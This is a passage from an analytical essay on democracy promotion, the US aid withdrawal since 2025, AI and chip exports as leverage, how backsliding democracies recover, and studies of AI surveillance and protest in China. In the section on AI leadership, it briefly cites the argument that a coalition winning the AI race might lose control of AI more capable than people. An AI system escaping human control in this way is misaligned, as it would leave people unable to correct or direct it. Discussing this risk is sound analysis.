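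*Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2020) reports that the effect fell dramatically after 2001. Democracy Digest, a blog of the National Endowment for Democracy, which distributes American grants to democrats abroad, quotes figures that Samantha Power gave when she ran USAID. Between 1992 and 2000, $10 million was associated with a gain of 7 points on V-Dem's electoral index, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Between 2001 and 2014, the same sum was associated with a gain of a third of a point. As a share of the scale, 7 points is about three times the 2007 estimate for nearly the same years, so neither estimate is very reliable on its own. But the decline after 2001 is too large for a change of scale to explain easily.

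Finkel and colleagues found that the later aid worked better in countries that got little American security assistance, had received little democracy aid before and were midway between autocracy and democracy. It worked less well where democracy was eroding, which is discouraging because V-Dem now counts more than twice as many autocratizing countries as democratizing ones. Outside help may still matter in some cases. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* reports that V-Dem researchers examined eight countries that had reversed their autocratization and listed international support among the things that seemed to have helped.

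Later research by others is mostly favourable, with many qualifications. *Democracy Aid* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) cites a review of 90 studies which found that democracy aid is more likely than ordinary development aid to strengthen democracy, and a study of EU projects in 126 countries that found a positive effect. Aid works better when it goes through civic groups than through governments. Kelemen and Knutsen want European donors to spend more, but they acknowledge that the results are mixed. They also cite evidence that governments become more repressive after a sudden cut in aid to civic groups. A sudden cut could therefore leave activists worse off than a gradual one, since they have become visible to the police and can no longer pay their lawyers.

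### The withdrawal since 2025

The United States withdrew in this way in 2025. President Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and in March the administration said it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The agency stopped running foreign aid on 1 July, and the State Department took over what was left. The White House asked for no money for the NED in its 2026 budget, though Congress kept it running.

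Some of the changes had almost no effect on spending. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American embassies to stop commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless an important national interest was at stake. The State Department's human rights reports had helped put pressure on Latin American dictators, but the next ones left out much of the usual material on elections and freedom of assembly.

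The United States still had powerful economic leverage in 2025, but used it to protect a former president accused of plotting a coup. In July, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded that Brazil stop prosecuting Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him in September anyway. Brazil sells far more to China than to the United States, which made the threat easier to resist.

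European governments have not filled the gap. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and France and Germany also made cuts. In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan against foreign disinformation and election interference that includes a new centre where governments can share information. The plan mainly protects EU members and countries hoping to join, and it does not replace grants to news outlets elsewhere, such as a newspaper in Zambia.

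None of this required AI. The American change came from an election and a different view of the national interest, and the European one came largely from tight budgets and fear of Russia.

### Could leadership in AI start a wave?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known case that AI could give democracies a decisive advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei writes that, at best, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies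 keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) defends the same policy on chips but pays more attention to abuse by democratic governments. He would let them use AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Anthropic would probably profit from a policy that favours American developers and holds back Chinese ones. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the argument closely.

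In Gunitsky's terms, Amodei proposes inducement backed by superior force, and hopes that imitation will follow. But a shock has to be large and sudden, and a lead of a few months over Chinese developers is neither. It could become both if AI speeds up its own development enough to widen the lead, which is why Amodei thinks the next few years matter so much. People abroad would also have to credit the lead to democracy. A handful of companies build the leading models, and an autocrat who admires the models can buy access to them without holding elections. If AI put millions of Americans out of work while an autocracy shared the gains widely, the United States could lead in the technology and still discredit its political system, much as it did in the Depression.

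The democratic wave of 1991 is a discouraging precedent because it partly rolled back, like most others, even though the United States remained the only superpower for years afterwards. Many of the new democracies in Africa and the former Soviet Union failed. A more durable American lead would not have prevented these failures unless the United States had been prepared to intervene constantly, and David Edelstein, another of the book's reviewers, doubts that regimes imposed by force last.

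Other critics think the race itself is a mistake. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a coalition that won the race might lose control of what it had built. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state about to lose would sabotage its rival's data centres rather than accept permanent inferiority. If they are right, trying to gain a decisive lead could start a war before it helped democracy spread.

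An AI shock could also work against democracy. If China suddenly took a clear lead and grew much richer, other governments might copy its political system without any prompting. So far China has preferred doing business to promoting its form of government, but Gunitsky doubts that this restraint will last, judging by how earlier rising powers behaved. An AI shock in either direction is a possibility to watch for, though nothing so far resembles one.

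### Chips and models as leverage

Democracies control much of what other countries need to build advanced AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. In principle, these governments could make free elections a condition of export licences, as the EU does for membership.

In practice, the US has used its control over chip exports for purposes other than promoting democracy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners got almost unrestricted access to chips, but Poland and Portugal, both democracies, were in the same middle group as Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and agreed to large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both closed autocracies.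 In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. These policies were about security, investment and revenue, and none required a ruler to hold an election. One would expect this from Levitsky and Way's framework, in which leverage does little for democracy when the powerful state wants something else more. Similarly, Finkel and colleagues found that democracy aid achieved less alongside heavy security assistance.

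If a future American government wanted to use AI exports to support democracy, access to models would be a more flexible tool than chips. A seller cannot easily take chips back once a ruler has them, but a company could suspend access to a model that runs in an American data centre the day after a stolen election. The threat would be serious if ministries, banks and hospitals had come to rely on the model. Carrying it out would also hurt ordinary people, including the opposition, and governments that saw it happen would look for another supplier.

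Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download and run, and a foreign government can't attach conditions to a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Chips are harder to replace, because China still struggles to make the most advanced ones in large numbers. So Chinese alternatives have weakened the leverage from supplying models more than the leverage from supplying computing power. A ruler might also accept a slightly worse model to stay independent, which is the kind of choice gatekeepers make.

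Wealth from AI could reduce the leverage that democracies have over autocracies. Oil has long allowed the Gulf monarchies to ignore Western advice about elections, and a government that earned as much from automated industry would have as little need for aid or loans. But the first profits will probably go to the countries that own the models, chips and power stations, and a poor autocracy that buys all three from abroad could become more dependent than before. Rich autocracies such as the Emirates are the most likely to escape outside pressure because they can afford their own data centres, but they were never very exposed to that pressure.

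AI could also make some direct help cheaper. Observers can use it to read thousands of photographed tally sheets on election night and compare them with the official result, and a small civic group can translate a legal complaint without paying a translator. These savings matter to organisations that have lost their American grants, but they do not replace an ambassador who can warn a general that his army will stop receiving spare parts if he stages a coup.

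The decline in American willingness to support democracy abroad since 2025 has done measurable damage, while the loss of leverage through AI is still mostly a forecast. The decline in willingness is also easier to reverse. A new president could restore the grants and tell embassies to speak up again, although experienced staff and local partners would take years to replace. But a new president could not restore leverage over a ruler who no longer needed anything from the West. If American support stays low while autocracies become more self-sufficient, a later government that wants to help democrats abroad may have much less to offer or to threaten.

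## How backsliding democracies recover

Foreign support helps reverse a slide toward autocracy only where strong domestic groups can use it, according to a 2025 V-Dem policy brief on such reversals. Recovery therefore depends mainly on a country's own voters, judges, parties, officials and protesters.

### How elected leaders dismantle a democracy

Elected leaders now do most of the damage to democracies, usually over several years and largely by passing laws. They tend to target the media and civic groups first, because these tell voters what the government is doing. Then they put loyalists in the courts, the public broadcaster and the election commission, and change the rules those bodies enforce. By the next election the opposition has less money, less airtime and no impartial body to hear its complaints.

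After Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) took power in 2015, it refused to recognise judges whom the previous government had appointed to the constitutional court, and installed its own (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, 2025). A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. Within months, dozens of journalists and managers had been replaced or had resigned under pressure.

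Elections often suffer less than other institutions. Nord and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026* found that media censorship had become substantially worse in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries and repression of civic groups in 30, but the overall fairness of elections had declined substantially in only 20. In many of these countries, the opposition could still win an election, although conditions become more unfair to it each year.

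Early resistance to backsliding is difficult because opponents often disagree at that stage about whether there is anything to resist. Somer and McCoy call this "regime uncertainty" in *Alarm or Caution?* (2026). In 2010 Türkiye's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single referendum. Most of them extended rights, but a few made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Many democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", while others saw it as a step towards one-party rule. The second group turned out to be right, but they could not prove it at the time. People who raise the alarm too early can also look like sore losers, or convince their own supporters that voting is pointless.

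### Where they can be stopped

Elections stop more of these leaders than anything else. Democracies that pull back before breakdown typically do so because voters have removed the government, and V-Dem credits election integrity with a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Opposition parties improve their chances by forming broad alliances, especially early on. Independent courts can block a leader's attempts to change the rules, and election officials can insist on an honest count. Large protests have helped in many cases, although they sometimes provoke harsher repression. Rulers' own corruption and economic mismanagement also contribute to their defeat.

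Legislatures have a poor record of halting autocratization once it has begun, probably because the leader's party usually controls them. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means have a worse record. In Venezuela, opponents of President Hugo Chávez tried a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. Chávez stayed in power, and the boycott helped his party take complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court.

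### How often democracies recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (2024), a working paper by Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, counts a recovery as a U-turn only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline. The country need not ever have been a democracy. Of the 98 U-turns the paper lists between 1900 and 2022, 54 began in autocracies that became harsher and then eased off. Thailand is a current example.

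This is why percentages that look contradictory can all be correct. The first two figures below come from the abstract of the 2025 published version, and the others come from V-Dem's policy brief.

| Starting group | What happened next | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All autocratization episodes since 1900 | U-turn | 52% |
| All autocratization episodes, last 30 years | U-turn | 73% |
| Episodes that began in a democracy, since 1900 | Democratic breakdown | about 80% |
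| Episodes that began in a democracy, since 1900 | Breakdown, then a U-turn | 46% |
| Democracies that broke down, 1994–2023 | Democracy returned in a U-turn | 54% |

Of every 100 democracies that start to backslide, about 80 become autocracies. About 46 of those 80 return to democracy fairly soon, and the other 34 stay autocratic for much longer. Of the 20 that have not broken down, about half have stopped backsliding and the rest are still backsliding. So a democracy that starts to backslide will probably break down, but if it does, it has roughly even odds of an early return to democracy.

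The 73% figure needs more caution than the rest. The working paper's figure for recent decades was 70%, based only on finished episodes, of which 32 out of 46 were U-turns. Another 40 episodes were still under way, and if none of them had ended in a U-turn, the share would have been 37%. The calculation therefore left out some of the most persistent declines, including those in Hungary, India and Serbia, which all began before 2010.

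### Why the first ten years matter

Successful reversals tend to come early. On average, countries that made a U-turn began to recover about five years after the decline began, or roughly one electoral cycle. V-Dem found no democracy that broke down and then regained its former level after more than ten years of autocratization, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

The longer a ruler stays in power, the more they benefit from ordinary changes. Judges retire and loyalists replace them. Independent newspapers run out of money, experienced opponents emigrate, and younger officials have never worked for anyone else. Ghana's military ruler, Jerry Rawlings, took power at the end of 1981 and governed for over a decade before the country began to democratize. By then his government had reshaped the institutions, and there was no recent democracy to restore.

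Some of the pattern comes from the definition of a U-turn, though, which requires the recovery to start within five years of the end of the decline. Argentina's last junta seized power in 1976 and gave way to an elected government in 1983. The working paper does not count this as a U-turn, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery. V-Dem's method treats such a case as a new democratization. Leaving out late recoveries makes recovery look quick. Nord and colleagues admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but they chose it because most countries hold an election within that time.

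Weak rulers also tend to fall early, so we cannot tell from the figures how much an opposition gains by acting sooner. A leader who lasts ten years may have been stronger, richer or more popular from the start.

Even with these reservations, a return to democracy seems much more likely in the early years after a breakdown than later. For autocracies in general, Gleditsch and Ward's yearly estimate adds up to at most a 14% chance of becoming a democracy within a decade. A country whose democracy recently broke down has about an even chance of returning to democracy in a similar time. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures and periods, but the gap is very large.

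### Why so few recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues accept that democracies often recover from authoritarian episodes, and ask whether the recoveries last. They checked whether each country's score on the electoral index fell by more than 0.05 in the five years after it returned to democracy. Before 1994, about 82% of recoveries avoided such a drop. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

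Their figures are slightly inconsistent. They give the recent success rate as 10.5%, but two successes out of the 21 recoveries they report is 9.5%. Five of those recoveries finished in 2022, too late to judge, and two out of the remaining 16 is 12.5%. Either way, "nearly 90%" fairly describes the failure rate.

This finding is compatible with V-Dem's because V-Dem counts a success when democracy has recovered, whatever happens later, while Bianchi and colleagues count one only if the recovery lasts. Zambia is therefore a success by V-Dem's measure but not by theirs. Their test is also strict, since a fall of 0.05 is half of what V-Dem requires for a new episode of autocratization, and a country can lose that much and still be a democracy.

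Starting the clock when a U-turn ends exaggerates how often recoveries fail. Under V-Dem's rules, a U-turn can end when a country's score drops by 0.03 or more in a single year. The Maldives' recovery, for example, ended with a decline after the 2023 election. The five years therefore often begin at a peak, just before a fall. But this affects every period, so it cannot explain why the success rate dropped from 82% to about 10%.

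The kind of damage probably explains more of it. Many earlier recoveries followed a coup or a foreign occupation. When the Netherlands was liberated in 1945, it still had its prewar parties, laws and courts, and could largely restart them. An elected leader who erodes democracy leaves behind altered laws and judges loyal to him, who keep their posts after he has gone. Bianchi and colleagues stress this, and add that the people who defeat him may not want to give up the powers he gained.

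Maithripala Sirisena won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2015 by promising to limit the office's powers. Loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still filled many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform. In 2018 Sirisena himself dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the next presidential election.

Somer and McCoy counted recoveries differently and reached a similarly gloomy result. Of 25 countries that had backslid since 1990, only four (Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka) had recovered their original quality of democracy. Only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years, despite the upheavals just described. Six others had begun to recover and then slid back. V-Dem still scores Poland below its 2015 level, so even experts can disagree about whether a recovery is complete.

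### Brazil and Poland: stopped before breakdown

Jair Bolsonaro spent much of his presidency attacking Brazil's press, courts and voting machines. In October 2022 he lost by less than two percentage points to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had the backing of nine parties. The voters and Lula's alliance removed him, and the electoral court made sure the result counted. It ran the election independently of the government, ordered the removal of false claims from social media and announced the result the same evening. When Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023, the armed forces did not join them. The courts then barred Bolsonaro from office, which kept him off the ballot in 2026.

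AI played a small part in Brazil's 2022 election campaign. One widely shared fake showed a presenter of the country's main television news show announcing false poll figures. But most of the disinformation was text, edited video and ordinary lies, and the electoral court had to deal with all of it.

In Poland, PiS won the most votes in October 2023 but lost its majority. Turnout was about 74%, the highest since the end of communism. Three opposition groups, which had run for the lower house on separate lists, formed a government under Donald Tusk. This suggests that opposition parties don't need to run on a single list, as long as they can govern together afterwards.

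The opposition made the best-documented use of AI in that campaign. Tusk's party published an advertisement that used a synthetic copy of the prime minister's voice to read out leaked emails, and at first did not tell viewers the voice was fake. There is no evidence that the advertisement changed the result.

Tusk then faced the holdovers that Bianchi and colleagues describe. The Constitutional Tribunal obstructed his media reform, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his veto. Tusk could either obey institutions that his opponents had captured and achieve little, or bypass them and weaken the rule of law he had promised to restore. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, backed by PiS, won the presidency, so the veto stayed with an opponent of the government. Poland's liberal index has risen by 0.23 since 2022, a large gain, but the government still lacks the power to complete its reforms.

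### South Korea: a legislature that worked

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff delayed the troops while members climbed fences to get inside. Some soldiers were plainly reluctant to use force. Within a few hours, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, had voted unanimously to end martial law. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters elected his opponent Lee Jae-myung president in June.

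The legislature succeeded here because the opposition already had a majority in it. Yoon had also removed any regime uncertainty, since soldiers breaking the windows of parliament were plainly attacking democracy, whereas democrats can disagree for years about a clause on judicial appointments. South Korea is therefore better evidence of how well a democracy can respond to an open attack than to a slow one.

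AI contributed little that night, when phones and live video brought people to the Assembly, but it may have mattered indirectly through YouTube, which uses AI to choose what it recommends. Yoon also sent troops to the election commission to look for evidence that elections had been rigged, a theory popular on YouTube channels he was said to follow. Nobody knows how much YouTube's recommendations influenced him.

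### Zambia: recovery and relapse

Zambia grew more autocratic from 2011, and V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy from 2013. In August 2021 Hakainde Hichilema defeated President Edgar Lungu, whose government had once jailed him for treason. The opposition party campaigned, while a wide range of civic groups worked to keep the election credible. By 2022 the country was a democracy again, and the new government soon abolished the crime of insulting the president.

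Reform then stalled while the economy remained weak. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Hichilema's government became intolerant of critics, stopped opposition parties from organising and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the American embassy warned its citizens about it. V-Dem again classified Zambia as an electoral autocracy for 2025, though its score was close enough to the threshold that measurement error could explain the change. V-Dem made that judgement before the general election due in August 2026.

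The documented tools in Zambia are police powers and restrictive laws, not AI. But a law that lets officials intercept more messages becomes more useful to them when software can read the messages, as the next section discusses. The main lesson is about incentives, since Hichilema's government found these powers convenient even though he had suffered under them himself.

### Hungary: an election after sixteen years

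Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, when Hungary was a liberal democracy. By the end of 2025 its liberal index had fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest drop among countries whose current decline did not follow a recent democratization. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In April 2026 his party, Fidesz, lost heavily to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had once belonged to Fidesz circles.

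Voters were decisive in removing Fidesz from power in Hungary, and Magyar gave them a single party to vote for after years of divided opposition. Carothers argues in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026) that corruption was a primary reason for Fidesz's collapse, and credits independent journalists and civic groups with exposing it. Hungary had lost much of its free press by then, but what remained was enough to help expose the corruption.

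Fidesz's side made conspicuous use of generative AI in the campaign. In late 2025 Orbán's political director shared an AI-generated video in which Magyar appeared to promise pension cuts. Fidesz still lost, which shows that a government with sixteen years in office, friendly media and AI-made propaganda can be voted out. One defeat does not show that such videos are harmless, since they may have reduced the margin.

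Tisza also won more than two thirds of the seats, so it can amend the constitution alone. Poland's new government, by contrast, lacked the power to undo much of what it inherited. Tisza has closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to intimidate civic groups. It has also created an agency to recover stolen public assets and decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office. By the end of November it had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, as Global Rift reports in *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

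Removing Orbán's loyalists may be necessary, and Magyar's party can do it legally with its two-thirds majority. Orbán, too, had a two-thirds majority and changed the constitution legally. Hanson reports in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) that many Hungarians broadly support the reforms, while analysts warn of a backlash. The best sign of repair would be new judges and officials who rule against Magyar and keep their jobs, but so far there has been little time for that to happen.

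Hungary will also test the ten-year limit. V-Dem's pattern concerns countries regaining their former level of democracy, so a change of government alone is not an exception to it, and V-Dem has not yet scored 2026. If Hungary returns to its 2009 level, it will be the clearest exception so far.

### The United States: a chance of a U-turn

V-Dem dates the American decline from 2024, so the midterm elections of November 2026 came well within the usual time for a reversal. The decline had been unusually fast. President Trump's second administration lowered the liberal index as much in its first year as Orbán had in about four. The legislature's ability to check the executive fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the Republican majority in Congress rarely used its powers.

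The administration also tried to gain more control over elections. Trump signed an order requiring people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote, and the Justice Department sued 24 states that would not hand over their voter records. But the states run American elections, which makes it hard for the federal government to take them over. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

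Voters did this, with the thousands of state and local officials who ran the count. From January 2027 the new majorities can investigate the administration, demand documents and refuse it money. The election therefore affects the part of American democracy that had suffered most. The president keeps his veto and his control of the executive branch until January 2029, and convicting him in an impeachment trial would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. V-Dem's general finding about legislatures is discouraging, but the leader's own party controlled most of those legislatures. For now the midterms are an opportunity for a U-turn and a sign that a governing party can still lose.

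AI was a campaign issue, over jobs and electricity bills among other things, and campaigns used it to make advertisements, including fake footage of opponents. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded afterwards that the issue did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. AI's effect as a campaign tool is harder to judge, and the section on propaganda discusses it.

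### Two ways AI could change the odds

In four of these six cases, the turning point came by mid-2025, when AI was much less capable than it is now. Even in 2026, governments used AI mostly to make campaign material. The six cases show how democracies reverse backsliding when rulers still depend on large numbers of people. To weaken that process, AI would have to do at least one of two things.

Advanced AI could lower the chance that backsliding is reversed while reversal is still possible, for instance by helping a government find organisers before a protest or persuade undecided voters. Or it could help the ruler consolidate power sooner. Orbán needed years to fill the state with people he trusted. A ruler who could replace unreliable officials with software might need far fewer loyalists and much less time.

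A simple calculation shows why both the yearly chance of recovery and the time available matter. Suppose an opposition has a 10% chance of restoring democracy in each of ten years and almost none after that, which gives it a 65% chance overall. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 7%, the overall chance falls to 52%. If the yearly chance stays at 10% but the ruler is secure after six years, the overall chance is 47%. With both changes, it is 35%. These numbers are invented, and real chances come mostly at elections and crises, not evenly each year. That makes lost time more serious, because ten years usually include at least two national elections, while six may include only one.

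The two effects would also look different in the data. If AI lowers the chance of reversal, governments that are already backsliding should lose fewer elections and survive more protests than similar governments did before. If it speeds up consolidation, they might keep losing power at the usual rate in their first few years, while the recoveries that now come in the sixth or eighth year disappear. Researchers would notice the second effect later, because it would only appear in those later years.

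## Surveillance and the ability to organise protest

Voters can't remove a ruler who cancels the election or invents the result. His opponents then have to threaten him in some other way, usually by gathering in crowds too large for the police to control. Such a crowd nearly always starts with a few people, and AI could let the police identify them while they are still few enough to arrest easily.

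### Why protests surprise rulers

In September 1977 the CIA judged that Iran was stable and its shah secure, but he fled the country sixteen months later. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that even Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

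Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, the side a person takes in public depends on how others will reward or punish them and on the discomfort of professing something they do not believe. The rewards and punishments depend on how many people are already on each side. The larger the opposition looks, the safer it is to join, so at some point a person who dislikes the government stops pretending. Each person who switches makes the opposition look larger, which may persuade someone else to switch. A government can therefore lose what looked like solid support within weeks, after an event that seemed trivial. The revolution looks inevitable in hindsight because everyone can now see how many people wanted it.

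*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows that a small change in people's willingness to join can stop a protest from growing. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose a square holds 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the protest would end with one participant, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

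More generally, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is no higher than r. If a share r has joined so far, the share at the next step is F(r), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Sudden jumps can happen even without Granovetter's neat row of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The formula gives a protest of about 4 people if the standard deviation is 12, but everyone joins if it is 13. So even a government that knew its people's average opinion precisely could fail to see an uprising coming.

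The square could also fill if everyone arrived together. In Granovetter's second crowd, all 100 people would then stay, because each would see 99 others. They fail to protest only because nobody can coordinate their arrival.

### How surveillance can stop a protest from growing

Surveillance can help the police arrest the people who would protest first. If they arrest the person with threshold 0 in the first crowd, nobody protests. If they arrest the person with threshold 5, the protest stops at five people, but arresting the person with threshold 50 still leaves a crowd of 50. Surveillance can also raise thresholds, because people who expect a camera to identify them wait for a larger crowd before they join. Police who read people's messages can also discover a plan to arrive together.

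Real crowds are harder to break up because a large city may have hundreds of people at each low threshold, and the police would have to find most of them to open a gap. Surveillance can also make people angry enough to lower their thresholds. Evidence is therefore needed to tell whether surveillance reduces protest overall.

Governments tried to prevent protests long before they had AI. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed by Cheung (2024), calls this preventive repression and argues that China's version relies less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on its huge network of people. Any estimate of AI's contribution therefore has to count only what AI adds to that network.

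### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The most careful attempt to measure how AI surveillance affects protest is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and collected 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. The agencies bought more AI in the three months after unrest, so the places with the most AI also tend to be the places with the most unrest. This makes it hard to measure the AI's effect.

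To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather and which the police cannot change. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted whether unrest elsewhere in China would also occur in a given place. They then tested whether weather that usually brought people out did so less where the police already had a lot of AI.

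A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's accumulated AI purchases cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside public security also made no difference, so the result is probably not just due to some places being richer or better run.

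The study has several weaknesses. Although the weather was random, the AI purchases were not, and a police department that buys AI may be getting more active in other ways too, though allowing for police hiring barely changed the result. In some versions of the main test, the estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

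*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper listed for a conference in August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and recognition. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without recognition had no reliable effect on a city's total. They discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a little further away. The city comparison is only a correlation, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier for protesters to move out of a camera's view than to avoid police who have their names and addresses.

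### Arresting a few people instead of paying off many

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined how Chinese local governments use better information. He argues that a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to spend money on everyone, for instance on welfare, to keep the mildly unhappy from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

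Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks. If someone on a police blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in the two groups and found that counties in the early prefectures spent 4–12% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the method.

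The second phase added street cameras, in three waves of pilot counties completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, or one more for every ten counties. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the new systems. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data.

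If Xu is right, surveillance lets rulers spend less on ordinary people because they know whom to arrest. But people who get less from the government have more reason to protest, so a ruler might prevent protests for years while the number of people willing to join a large one grows.

Surveillance also lets rulers monitor their own staff. China's cities employ grid workers, who each watch a set of households and settle disputes, but these workers often skip patrols or invent reports. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who used 51,611 government contracts to identify cities that had begun tracking them, for example by following their phones and requiring live photos from their rounds. Protests in those cities fell by a statistically significant amount. If this result holds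 up, some of the effect of digital surveillance comes from making Pei's human network work harder.

The effect of surveillance on ordinary citizens may not last. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. They found that surveillance made people more compliant, but the effect weakened as people got used to being watched and revised their view of the risk.

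Meanwhile, recorded protests in China have kept rising as digital controls tighten. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites data on this from the China Dissent Monitor, a project that logs protests. This does not contradict the city studies, because surveillance may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and unfinished flats cause more. But it does show that the effect of surveillance is small enough for an economic slump to outweigh it.

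### Why protest campaigns now fail more often

Most of China's local protests are about wages, land or housing, and few threaten the regime, so testing whether surveillance protects rulers requires looking at campaigns that try to remove them. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who keeps a worldwide record of such campaigns, reports in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (2022) that nonviolent ones had their lowest success rate in more than a century. According to Chenoweth's figures, as given in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, puts the failure rate of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 at about 90%. This figure may look so much worse because it covers a narrower group of movements.

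Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute part of this record. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they reanalysed the data behind the well-known claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed much more often than violent ones, and found no clear basis for it. They question the gap between the two kinds of campaign rather than the recent decline. But they found unstable estimates, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage.

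In an interview published as Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth linked the decline to "smart repression" and said that governments had caught up with whatever advantage the internet once gave activists. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth's 2020 article, mainly blames changes in the movements themselves, which have also been attracting fewer people. Social media may be partly responsible, because it lets movements gather large crowds within days without building the local branches that would sustain a strike for months. This fits Weyland's argument that slower, better-organised challenges succeed more often.

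Two further explanations involve no change in tactics on either side. As nonviolent protest became more popular, weaker movements probably tried it too, which would lower the average success rate. And the autocracies that survived until 2010 had outlasted several waves of democratization, so they were probably harder to topple than those that had fallen.

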